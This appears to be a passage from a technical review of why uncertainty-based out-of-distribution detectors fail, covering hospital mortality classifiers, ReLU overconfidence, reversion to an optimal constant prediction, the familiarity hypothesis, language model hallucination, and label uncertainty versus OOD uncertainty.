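For single classifiers, the uncertainty scores were confidence and entropy. For models that combine several predictions, they were the standard deviation of the predicted probability, predictive entropy and mutual information. With two classes, entropy always falls as confidence rises, so both scores rank patients identically and must have the same AUROC. Temperature scaling does not change this ranking. Agreement among these variants therefore counts as only one result, and only the standard deviation and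 mutual information provide separate evidence that the failure recurs across scores.

### Corrupted values

The first experiment closely matches the theorem. Ulmer and colleagues picked one feature at random, multiplied it by 10 for every patient in the test set, and checked whether uncertainty separated the corrupted records from the originals. They repeated this for 100 features, averaged the results, and did the same with factors of 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

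A useful detector should do better as the corruption grows. Most of the classifiers instead did worse with every uncertainty score, and their AUROC fell far below 0.5. The results were similar on both collections.

The networks also had only one hidden layer, with 30 units for MIMIC-III and 75 for eICU. The result in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* implies that such networks should reach their final affine function early. But Ulmer and Cinà developed the theorem to explain this experiment after the fact, so its agreement with the results is not a confirmed prediction.

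Four models did not follow the pattern, for different reasons. The autoencoder and probabilistic PCA lack the mechanism that causes the failure. They have no softmax to saturate, and their scores keep growing as a value moves away from the data.

The anchored ensemble consists of ordinary ReLU classifiers, so its scores must converge too. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that it did well because its more diverse members disagree more often far from the data, which would keep the constant score high. Anchoring lowered mortality AUROC by about 0.01, so a ReLU classifier can avoid the reversal in this test and still predict mortality well.

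Bayes-by-Backprop is a weaker counterexample because the study attributes its success mostly to underfitting, or not learning the task properly. Networks that have learned little about mortality can easily disagree about an extreme value, but their predictions would be useless to a hospital.

### Patient groups withheld from training

Because real changes in a hospital's patients rarely consist of one enormous value, Ulmer and colleagues removed whole groups of patients from the training data, retrained the models and presented the missing patients as OOD. With advice from medical professionals, they chose groups by sex, ethnicity, admission type and diagnosis, such as epilepsy or acute kidney failure. In MIMIC-III, they also held out newborns.

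The classifiers recognised only the newborns as out-of-distribution. The autoencoder and probabilistic PCA failed on the other groups too, although less badly in some cases, such as elective admissions. Neither has a softmax, so saturation cannot be the whole cause. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that many patients in the missed groups are scattered among the training patients, even though a lot of their features differ on average.

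Those differences are smaller than they sound. For each feature, the study tested whether the group's average differed from the average of the remaining training patients at a significance level of 0.01. About 70% of features differed for newborns, the highest share of any MIMIC-III group. In eICU, the share was higher for both elective admissions (81%) and acute kidney failure (75%), yet the models missed both groups.

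With thousands of patients, even tiny differences are statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the threshold for significance is about 0.04 standard deviations for the elective admissions in eICU. If a normally distributed feature differs by that much, a detector that uses it alone has an AUROC of 0.51. Hundreds of such features together could allow better detection, but the percentage of significant features is a poor measure of how separable a group is. Newborns probably stood out because of the size of their differences rather than the number.

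The newborns were also the group for which a warning mattered most, because the ordinary networks and ensembles ranked their mortality risk worse than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.36. The ensemble that Toure and Stephens later tested also detected newborns fairly well.

Emergency and urgent admissions in MIMIC-III show the danger more clearly. Models trained without these patients had a mortality AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.75 on them (excluding Bayes-by-Backprop), and the models' uncertainty identified them barely as well as guessing. Some of the loss in accuracy may simply come from having very little training data, because removing this group removed 87% of the stays.

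### One collection as unfamiliar data for the other

In the last experiment, Ulmer and colleagues trained models on one collection and used the other as OOD data, and vice versa. The two collections hardly overlapped in a two-dimensional plot of their records. The density models separated them best in both cases, and most of the classifiers did poorly.

Four models were exceptions, but only when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU. The anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop did well, and dropout and the bootstrapped ensemble improved slightly. None of them repeated this when the datasets were swapped. The study attributes the good results to peculiarities of the training data and of the weights the models happened to learn.

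Low uncertainty may have been justified here. All the models except Bayes-by-Backprop still ranked patients' risk of death well on the other collection, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.91, at least as good as on their own collection. Flagging these records as OOD would have been correct under the looser definition, but it would not have prevented many wrong predictions.

### The same test with other networks and scores

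*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) repeated the hospital tests with newer data and many more detectors. It shares an author with the 2020 and 2021 papers, so it is not fully independent, but it separates the possible causes much better. It tested seven density models and 17 detectors that work on top of a trained classifier, using data from 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston collection.

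The three types of classifier were a fully connected network, a ResNet (which adds shortcut connections and batch normalisation) and a transformer designed for tables. The next table shows AUROC on eICU when one random feature was multiplied by 10, 100 or 1,000. MDS measures how far a network's internal features lie from the training clusters.

| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
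| Fully connected, confidence | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Fully connected, MDS | 0.685 | 0.828 | 0.892 |
| ResNet, confidence | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| ResNet, MDS | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| Transformer, confidence | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Transformer, MDS | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.875 |
| Autoencoder | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |

Each figure is an average over 100 choices of feature and five training runs. The runs differed little; at a factor of 1,000, the fully connected network's confidence had a spread of about 0.02. On MIMIC-IV, confidence also fell to 0.218 for the fully connected network and 0.231 for the ResNet, but rose to 0.629 for the transformer.

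The best evidence that the failure is systematic for corrupted values is that it recurs across datasets and training runs and grows with the shift. It also disappears when the detector uses distances between the same network's internal features. The corrupted records are therefore easy to distinguish from uncorrupted ones using information already in the network's features.

The energy score had an AUROC of 0.138 for the fully connected network at a factor of 1,000, almost the same as for confidence, as expected when one logit becomes very large. A gradient-based score reached only 0.132, which is consistent with vanishing gradients.

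The ReAct detector comes close to testing the mechanism directly. It caps a trained network's internal activations before computing the score, so they can no longer grow with the input. For the ResNet at a factor of 1,000, AUROC was 0.748 with ReAct, against 0.168 for confidence and 0.185 for energy. For the fully connected network, ReAct reached only 0.313, perhaps because even bounded logits can produce very high confidence.

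The reason the transformer behaves differently is less clear. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit attention, which lets the network account for relationships between features. Layer normalisation, which transformers normally use, is another possible explanation because it bounds the logits. The ResNet uses batch normalisation, which does not bound the logits for distant inputs, and the ResNet's ranking was also reversed. The study did not test attention and normalisation separately. In two-dimensional plots, the transformer's confidence rose in some directions away from the data and fell in others, so its advantage is not guaranteed.

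When Azizmalayeri and colleagues used MIMIC-IV and eICU as OOD data for each other, the results depended heavily on which one the networks were trained on. For networks trained on MIMIC-IV, confidence had AUROCs of 0.134 (fully connected) and 0.195 (ResNet), while MDS had 0.989 and 0.997. For networks trained on eICU, confidence had 0.512 and 0.636. They suggest that eICU makes networks less overconfident because it covers many hospitals and so contains more varied patients. Whatever the reason, the AUROC for confidence fell far below 0.5 only when the networks were trained on MIMIC-IV, so the design alone does not determine the outcome.

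The study also repeated the experiment with patient groups, separating eICU patients by ethnicity and by age. Confidence had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.51 for all three networks. Other methods did little better, with MDS between 0.51 and 0.59, the autoencoder at 0.55 and 0.50, and no method above 0.61. This matches the 2020 result that density models also fail on such groups. The most likely explanation is overlap between the groups.

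Confidence did better when the MIMIC-IV training data came only from patients first admitted to a cardiac unit, and patients from other units were OOD. Its AUROC was 0.660 for the fully connected network and 0.776 for the transformer, compared with 0.794 for the autoencoder. Some changes in the patient population are therefore detectable, and a classifier's confidence can detect a good part of them.

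### Newer models for tables

TabPFN is a transformer that takes labelled rows from a new table as context and predicts the labels of other rows without any further training. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 14 tables, leaving one class out of the context to serve as OOD data. All the test rows came from new people, places or time periods, so a good detector had to accept a new person in a known class and reject an unknown class.

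Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.566 across the tables. On four of them, its AUROC was between 0.13 and 0.24, although a simple measure of distance to the nearest context rows reached 0.83 to 0.87 on three of those four. At first this looks like the hospital results, where the confidence score was also reversed and a distance score worked.

The causes are at least partly different. On a table of recorded gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures by familiar people, 0.76 for an unknown gesture and 0.51 for known gestures by new people. Confidence varied in this case rather than staying at a fixed level, but it fell more for new people than for the unknown gesture. This reversed the ranking, because the new people's gestures belonged to known classes.

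On three other tables, rows far from the context did receive higher confidence, as in the hospital experiments. But the ReLU theorem does not apply to TabPFN. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict labels may not keep the features that distinguish an unknown class from the known ones, so rows of that class can look like rows of a known class. An AUROC below 0.5 is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism.

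The average AUROC of confidence rose from 0.566 to 0.676 when the familiar test rows came from people or places already in the context. Benchmarks that split rows at random can therefore make detectors look better than they will be on new customers or patients.

### Images and text

Large image benchmarks show many failures but little sign that overgeneralised uncertainty causes them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models that classify images into ImageNet's thousand classes. They explain the failures differently, but their results are still useful here. The OOD images came from three datasets: ImageNet-OOD (photographs of other classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (wildlife and plants).

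With confidence as the score, the average FPR@95 was 66.5%, so detectors that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted about two-thirds of the unfamiliar ones. The averages for entropy, energy and the largest logit were all above 60%. These results are poor for a safeguard but better than guessing, which would give 95%. Ordinary photographs did not come close to causing complete saturation, which would give at least 95%, or the almost complete reversals that Kristiadi and colleagues' magnified noise produced in several cases.

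The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The largest logit missed 49% of Textures images on average, and more than 70% of ImageNet-OOD images. Texture close-ups were easier to detect than photographs of ordinary objects, but they should have been harder if distance from the training data caused the failure.

Comparing architectures gives another reason for doubt. Changing from a ResNet to a transformer turned a reversed ranking into a useful one on hospital data with corrupted values, but it made little difference on photographs. A ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, were trained on the same ImageNet data. The ResNet uses ReLUs and batch normalisation, while standard vision transformers use GELUs and layer normalisation. With confidence as the score, FPR@95 was 77.4% for the ResNet and 79.7% for the transformer on ImageNet-OOD, and 66.2% and 67.2% on Textures.

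Scale and pretraining helped much more. The error on ImageNet-OOD fell from 83.2% for a small ResNet-18 to 56.2% for ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on images from the internet. On Textures it fell from 71.0% to 48.0%. The best models still missed about half of the unfamiliar images, but the size of the improvement suggests that what a network has learned matters a great deal.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It classified 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs correctly. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions, FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for the four scores, no better than guessing. On QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset, it was between 82.6% and 88.4% according to the paper's table, but the main text gives a figure above 92%.

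The SNLI result is easy to overinterpret. SNLI has the same three classes as BART's training data, so the shift is in the style and subject of the sentences, and high confidence may often be justified. BART's inputs are also words from a fixed vocabulary, so they can't grow without limit. BART does fail to detect the new data, but for some other reason.

Rankings of detectors do not transfer reliably between fields either. *OpenMIBOOD* tested 24 detectors on microscope images of tumour cells, videos of gallbladder surgery and brain scans. The methods that do best on ordinary photographs were often not the best on these images. Detectors in this benchmark are also meant to detect changes such as a different scanner or smoke in the surgical video, which brings the test closer to the hospital setting of the original claim.

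### Some failures are benchmark errors

An AUROC far below 0.5 can also come from a mistake in the test data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector tested on scanned documents. Memos were the OOD class, but the model had trained on memos, and the detector's reference set of familiar documents included those same memos. The detector therefore correctly treated them as familiar, and the benchmark counted this as a failure.

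Removing memos from the training data and retraining the model raised AUROC to 0.911. Two other distance-based detectors also improved, from 0.555 to 0.937 and from 0.634 to 0.924. The original model reached 0.936 when the OOD class was advertisements, which it had not been trained on. Balachandran retrained 35 models on documents and newsgroup posts to confirm the correction.

The paper proposes a quick check for this error. A simple linear classifier with access to the labels should separate a trained class almost perfectly from the others, while detectors without the labels do unusually badly. In 52 test cases with known answers, the check found 18 of 20 deliberate errors and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and Balachandran attributes that alarm to the difficulty of the pair rather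 than to an error. This error is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures reported on standard image benchmarks.

Contaminated test images can also inflate FPR@95 substantially. Balachandran cites 2023 work by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that some popular OOD datasets for ImageNet contain many objects from ImageNet's own classes, in some cases in more than half of the images. If half of the images in an OOD dataset are actually familiar, and a detector accepts 95% of those but only 30% of the truly unfamiliar ones, its measured FPR@95 is 62.5%, close to the averages in the ImageNet comparison. Those averages may therefore overstate the failure, depending on how clean each dataset is.

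Neither error can explain the results for corrupted hospital values. The researchers created the corruption themselves, and a value multiplied by 1,000 is usually far from anything in the training data. MDS, a distance-based detector, reached an AUROC of 0.892 on the same fully connected network where confidence scored only 0.142. If the training data had contained the corrupted records, MDS should have failed too, as distance-based detectors did on the memos.

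## Evidence that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs

Networks often become less confident when a shift changes what an image or text contains. Corrupted hospital records had the opposite effect because a single value grew far beyond its usual range. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give the most systematic evidence for the drop in confidence in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They propose that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions move towards the "optimal constant solution", the best guess it could make without seeing the input. For most classifiers this guess is uncertain, so the strangest inputs should be the easiest to detect from confidence.

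### The best guess without seeing the input

For training labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a loss $\ell$, the optimal constant solution is

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f, y_i).$$

With cross-entropy, the constant prediction with the lowest average loss gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. Suppose eight of ten patients survived. Predicting the same risk of death $q$ for everyone has an average loss of $-0.8\ln(1-q) - 0.2\ln q$. This is 0.64 at $q = 0.05$ and 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, with a minimum of 0.50 at $q = 0.2$, the share of patients who died.

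With ten equally common classes, the constant prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1, which is the maximum entropy. If one class is much more common than the others, the constant prediction can be fairly confident. In the 2020 hospital study, 13.2% of the MIMIC-III stays ended in death, so the constant prediction has a confidence of 0.868. If every unfamiliar patient received exactly this prediction, a familiar patient with a predicted risk of 40% would look more uncertain than any of them. AUROC would equal the share of familiar patients with a predicted risk below 13.2% or above 86.8%. Reversion is therefore most useful for detection when the classes are balanced, as in CIFAR-10.

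### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including Amazon reviews and photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions. They used ResNet and VGG-style networks for images and DistilBERT, a small language model, for text. Most of the shifts were covariate shifts, such as from photographs to sketches or from one group of reviewers to another. The networks learned to predict classes with a cross-entropy loss, rewards with squared error, or a number and its uncertainty with a Gaussian loss.

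To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The average probability that this classifier correctly gave to the test set was the OOD score, which is 0.5 for indistinguishable datasets and 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones. For the cross-entropy networks, they measured the distance between a prediction $p$ and the constant $p^*$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the test set:

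$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{p^*_c}.$$

If all $C$ classes are equally common, the distance equals $\ln C - H(p)$, so a smaller distance means a higher predictive entropy $H(p)$. With ten classes, a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has an entropy of 0.50 and a distance of 1.80.

As the OOD score rose, predictions moved closer to the constant. This trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and kinds of data. Networks trained with the Gaussian loss also predicted a larger spread on unfamiliar inputs. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero, because the predicted spread would then shrink too.

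To strengthen the shift in the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. This selection weakens the text result as evidence. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so the selection alone would move the average prediction towards the constant.

The distances are also averages over whole datasets. Average entropy can rise even if many unfamiliar images still receive confident predictions, so the trend is compatible with the average FPR@95 of 66.5% that Li and colleagues found for ImageNet classifiers.

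The loss determines which constant a network reverts to, and Kang and colleagues used this to make a network cautious. They trained it on CIFAR-10 to predict a reward of 1 for choosing the right class, $-4$ for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. Choosing a class without seeing the image gives an average reward of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, so a network that reverts to the optimal constant abstains. On this dataset and three others, such networks abstained more often as the shift grew, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. But the ordinary classifier had no confidence threshold, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting rewards is better than rejecting low-confidence inputs.

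### Why the network's constants take over

In a layer with input features $\phi$ and weight matrix $W$, the signal $W\phi$ is the part of the output that depends on the input. Training makes this signal large for features that point in the same directions as the training features. Unfamiliar inputs can produce feature vectors that are just as long but point in other directions.

Suppose a layer has one unit with weights $(1, 0)$. A familiar input with features $(4, 1)$ gives a signal of 4, while an unfamiliar input with features $(1, 4)$ gives a signal of 1, although both feature vectors have a length of 4.12. If later layers also weaken the signal, the losses multiply, so five layers that each pass on 80% of the usual signal leave 33% of it. The biases don't depend on the input, so they make up a larger share of the output as the signal shrinks.

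Kang and colleagues measured this in a small MNIST network with rotated digits and in a CIFAR-10 ResNet with noisy photographs. As the shift grew, less of the feature vector lay along the directions the weights responded to most, and $W\phi$ became smaller in the later layers. When they set the signal to zero near the end of the network, so that only the biases contributed, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They saw similar trends in an ImageNet network, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

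They also found two exceptions. Adversarial digits, which they had altered to mislead an MNIST classifier, produced predictions further from the constant than ordinary digits did. The other exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions approached the constant when the researchers blurred the faces but moved away from it when they added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, so they suspect it responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. In both exceptions the internal features grew larger, which is consistent with the mechanism.

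### What the theorem adds

Kang and colleagues also analysed two-class ReLU classifiers without biases. In theory, training such a network with very small steps moves its weights towards the smallest ones that separate the training data by a given margin. In deep and wide networks, each weight matrix is then close to rank one, so it responds almost only to one direction. If an unfamiliar input's features have only a small component in that direction at some layer, that layer removes most of the signal.

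Let $\varepsilon$ bound the average size of the unfamiliar features along that direction in some layer. For a network with $L$ layers, the theorem bounds the average size of the output, up to a constant factor, by

$$C_0\left(\varepsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right),$$

where $C_0$ limits the product of the layers' weight norms and $C_2$ is another constant. This bound is weaker than the verbal argument. As $L$ grows, the second term in the brackets approaches 1 instead of 0, so the bound approaches $C_0(\varepsilon + 1)$. But the weight norms already keep the output below $C_0$, because the theorem allows only inputs with a length of at most 1. An intermediate step in the proof has a tighter term that does go to zero with depth, but the final bound discards it.

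The theorem also assumes, without proving, that unfamiliar features have little or no component along the important direction. Measurements support this for some shifts. A separate result shows that in networks with one bias in the last layer, that bias depends only on the training examples with the smallest margin. It therefore approximates the optimal constant if those examples have roughly the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

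Networks can also be overconfident when their weights respond to only a few directions and an unfamiliar input happens to match one of them. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) builds on earlier work that links overconfidence to these dominant components. When Shinohara and Aizawa adjusted them in a ResNet-50, OOD images were easier to detect from the network's confidence than after ordinary fine-tuning. Results for a distance-based score were mixed.

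### Larger inputs and changed content

Reversion to a constant is compatible with the proof by Hein and colleagues that confidence approaches 1 far from the data. Kang and colleagues' theorem is about networks without biases, for which $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ whenever $\alpha$ is positive. Multiplying an unfamiliar input by 100 would therefore increase its logit gap from 0.2 to 20, for example. The theorem excludes this case by limiting the length of the input.

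A two-class model shows both effects. Let the logit gap between survival and death be

$$g = r\,m + b,$$

where $r$ is the size of the features, $m$ is how well they match the direction the network learned, and $b$ is the bias. In a real network, a change in the input can affect $r$ and $m$ together. If 80% of the training patients survived, a bias of $\ln 4 = 1.39$ reproduces the optimal constant solution when there is no signal.

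| Input | $r$ | $m$ | Signal $rm$ | Gap | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 5.4 | 0.995 |
| Unusual content | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Nothing the network recognises | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Familiar content, ten times larger | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 41.4 | 1.000 |
| Unusual content, ten times larger | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 6.4 | 0.998 |

The probability approaches 0.80 as the match disappears, whatever the size of the features, and approaches 1 (or 0, if the match is negative) as the features grow. The score becomes constant in both cases, but only 0.80 represents lower confidence than the prediction for the familiar patient. In the last row, the increase in size outweighs the poor match, so confidence is higher than for the familiar patient. A large enough input always has this effect unless the match is exactly zero.

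Hein and colleagues' MNIST classifier fits this account. It was much less confident on ordinary noise than on digits, but became nearly certain when the noise was slightly brighter.

Rocha and colleagues accept reversion as a counterexample to their claim that networks diverge far from the data. They suggest that in high dimensions, the output for a distant enough input reflects little more than the network's bias. But distance alone can't explain reversion, because Hein and colleagues' theorem holds for any number of dimensions. Whether a shift increases the signal or weakens the match seems to matter more.

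Pixel values have fixed limits, so shifts in images usually change content more than size. One exception, given by Ziomek and colleagues, is a robot whose camera records brighter pixels than any in its training images. Limits on pixel values don't guarantee reversion, since impulse noise stays within them and still enlarged the age network's features. In hospital data, a value in the wrong unit is a change in size, while an unusual combination of ordinary values is a change in content.

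### Detecting what is missing

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, had proposed a related explanation for why classifiers can detect new classes. They studied a detector that flags an image when its largest logit is low, and hypothesised that it works mainly because the image lacks familiar features, not because the network recognises anything new. A network trained on cats and dogs need not learn what a bicycle wheel looks like, but its logits can be low for a picture of a bicycle because the picture contains no fur.

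In one experiment, a network was trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. Images from the six known classes activated about ten features above a chosen threshold, while images from the four new classes activated about six.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features described the object or its background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight classes, such as dogs and trains, and used seven others, such as cats and buses, as new classes. They blurred the objects in known images to find which features responded to them. For the new image with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally detect an object and support its class accounted for 6.2 of the drop in the logit, and the other three groups of features together accounted for 1.3. Across all 857 new images, these features explained nearly all the variation in the maximum logit. However, on the new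 images that the detector scored as most familiar, they were more active than on typical known images.

The hypothesis implies that hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms, and blurring the known objects did reduce AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. It also implies that learning more features should help. Adding 80 further CIFAR-100 classes to the ten known ones during training raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

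They also expected the largest logit to detect new classes better than the distance-based score MDS. It did on the CIFAR-10 classes, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597 for MDS. But MDS did far better than confidence in the hospital tests in which one value was greatly enlarged.

An experiment by Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, helps explain the difference. They rescaled the features of OOD images in an ImageNet classifier and left those of familiar images unchanged. Doubling the features made MDS detect every OOD image, while halving them made it classify every one as familiar. A distance score can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs that enlarge a network's features and miss those that shrink them.

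Müller and Hein also found that natural OOD images often have larger feature vectors than ImageNet images, while noise images tend to have smaller ones. They attribute earlier reports of smaller OOD features mostly to simple networks with very long training. But *DAVIS* (2026) reports higher activations for familiar images across most features, so the pattern seems to depend on the network and the data. Larger features on unfamiliar images make feature size an unreliable test for unfamiliarity, but they don't rule out reversion, because Kang and colleagues' mechanism depends on how much of the feature vector lies in directions the weights use.

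A detector that looks for missing features should fail when those features are present. Dietterich and Guyer expect it to miss a new object that appears beside a familiar one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which classifiers confidently mistake new classes for very similar known ones. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) models OOD images that match some features of one known class but lack the features that class shares with related classes. Such an image could have a high logit for "dog" but unusually low logits for similar animals. A detector that used only the largest logit would miss this image, but one that also used the other logits might detect it.

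### How language models respond to unfamiliar questions

Language models also have default answers, but these need not be cautious. Developers first train a model on a large collection of text and then fine-tune it on examples of the desired responses. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model learns its default from the fine-tuning examples that go beyond what it already knew. If $D_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of those examples, the default is

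$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in D_{\mathrm{unf}}} \ell(P, y_i).$$

This is the same formula as before, restricted to the unfamiliar examples. The model can still learn the right answers to the familiar examples, so the labels of the familiar examples don't determine the default.

One experiment tested two versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. The first version was trained on unfamiliar examples whose answers were spread evenly across the four letters, and the second on unfamiliar examples whose answers were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both versions favoured the right answer. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's predictions moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second's moved towards 50% B and 50% C.

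The researchers also fine-tuned models on trivia questions. When the unfamiliar examples had real answers, the model increasingly gave wrong answers to unfamiliar test questions. When those examples were labelled "I don't know", it increasingly gave that response. A third model was trained on the "I don't know" label just as often, but not specifically on unfamiliar questions, and its responses did not vary with familiarity. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning labels cause the default response. But the researchers measured unfamiliarity by how badly the original model answered a question, which also reflects the question's difficulty. They leave partly familiar questions for later work.

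Rewards can have the same effect. In one experiment, a right answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. With four options, a random guess scores $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ on average, compared with $-3$ for abstaining, and the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining carried no penalty, it learned to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue more generally that training and common tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

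*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found evidence against a simpler default, a preference for famous names. When models had to choose between two scientists, they hallucinated less often if the wrong candidate was the more famous one.

Unfamiliar inputs can weaken the signal inside a language model, much as they do in image classifiers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared correct answers with two kinds of false ones. Some false answers depended little on the person or thing in the question, while others relied on a strong but misleading association, as when a model names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two often appear together.

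In the middle layers of LLaMA-3-8B, the internal representation of the subject was about 5% smaller for the first kind of error than for correct answers, but about the same size for the second kind. Existing detectors, including some that use internal representations, had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on the first kind but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the second. As with image classifiers, the detectors missed errors that involved familiar material. The difference in size can also be present before the first layer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that fake names could be distinguished from real ones with 83% accuracy using only the size of the input embeddings.

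A model's internal activity can distinguish unfamiliar names without making its answers cautious. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish language models on famous, obscure and invented people and places. The spread of activity across a model's units separated famous names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. Variation among five sampled answers, a measure of output uncertainty, had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.83 on athletes. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, the models refused twice and hedged once.

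Fine-tuning can make a model's response depend on an internal signal of unfamiliarity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) studied a chat model trained to refuse questions beyond its knowledge, and found internal directions that distinguished known from unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player, while strengthening the "known" direction led it to invent an answer about an unknown name.

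## The rival explanation that classifiers are asked the wrong question

Li and colleagues, whose ImageNet tests found that detectors accept most unfamiliar images, attribute this to a mismatch between two kinds of uncertainty rather than to extrapolation. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input (label uncertainty), while detection is about whether the input came from another distribution (OOD uncertainty). A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane has some feature that separates dogs from cats. On this view, the confident label is expected because the network was never trained to recognise anything else.

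### Label probabilities leave out how common an input is

Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of ID inputs at $x$, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of OOD inputs, and $\pi$ the share of OOD inputs among all those the system receives. Bayes' rule gives the quantity that a detector needs:

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

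A classifier estimates the probability of each label for an ID input at $x$. If a hospital starts to admit twice as many pneumonia patients and their death rate stays the same, the correct risk prediction for these patients does not change, even though they have become more common in the data. A classifier can therefore learn every risk perfectly without learning which patients are rare.

Knowing how common an input is would not be enough either. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values $-2$ and 2 are equally rare among ID inputs, but the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ is 0.0025 at $-2$ and 7.4 at 2. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend this ratio as a principled basis for detection, but computing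 it requires some assumption about the OOD inputs.

This reasoning shows that label uncertainty need not track OOD uncertainty. The two could still be related in practice, and the networks that became less confident as images grew stranger suggest that they often are.

### Three causes of the same symptom

A detector can miss an unfamiliar input for at least three reasons, which this section calls by the following names:

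- Extrapolated certainty: the input lies in a part of feature space without training data, and the classifier is as certain there as it is near the data, or more so. This is the cause that Ulmer and Cinà describe.
- Missing features: the network gives the input almost the same internal features as a familiar one, because training never rewarded it for keeping the difference.
- A mismatched score: the features do differ, but the score measures how hard it is to choose a label. A familiar image with two plausible labels then looks stranger than an unfamiliar image that clearly resembles one class.

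Li and colleagues attribute both missing features and mismatched scores to using a classifier for a task it was not trained on. The distinction between the two problems still matters because a better score can fix a mismatch but cannot recover features the network has discarded.

### Dogs, crowded photographs and stripes

To show how a classifier can lack the features needed to detect OOD inputs, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the OOD class. The network correctly classified 95% of test images from the three training classes. In a plot of the two main directions of its feature space, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. The Mahalanobis distance to the training classes, the basis of the MDS score, separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

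Extrapolation into regions without training data is an unlikely cause here, since the dogs appear to lie where the training data are dense. A two-dimensional plot could hide a difference between the dogs and the training data in some other direction, but a classifier needs few of the features that separate cats from dogs to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks.

A mismatched score can fail because familiar inputs are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes but carry only one label. Li and colleagues identified these photographs using human annotations and found that networks were much more uncertain about them than about other familiar images. Uncertainty scores separated the ambiguous photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The uncertainty was justified, but a detector would treat it as a sign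 of unfamiliarity.

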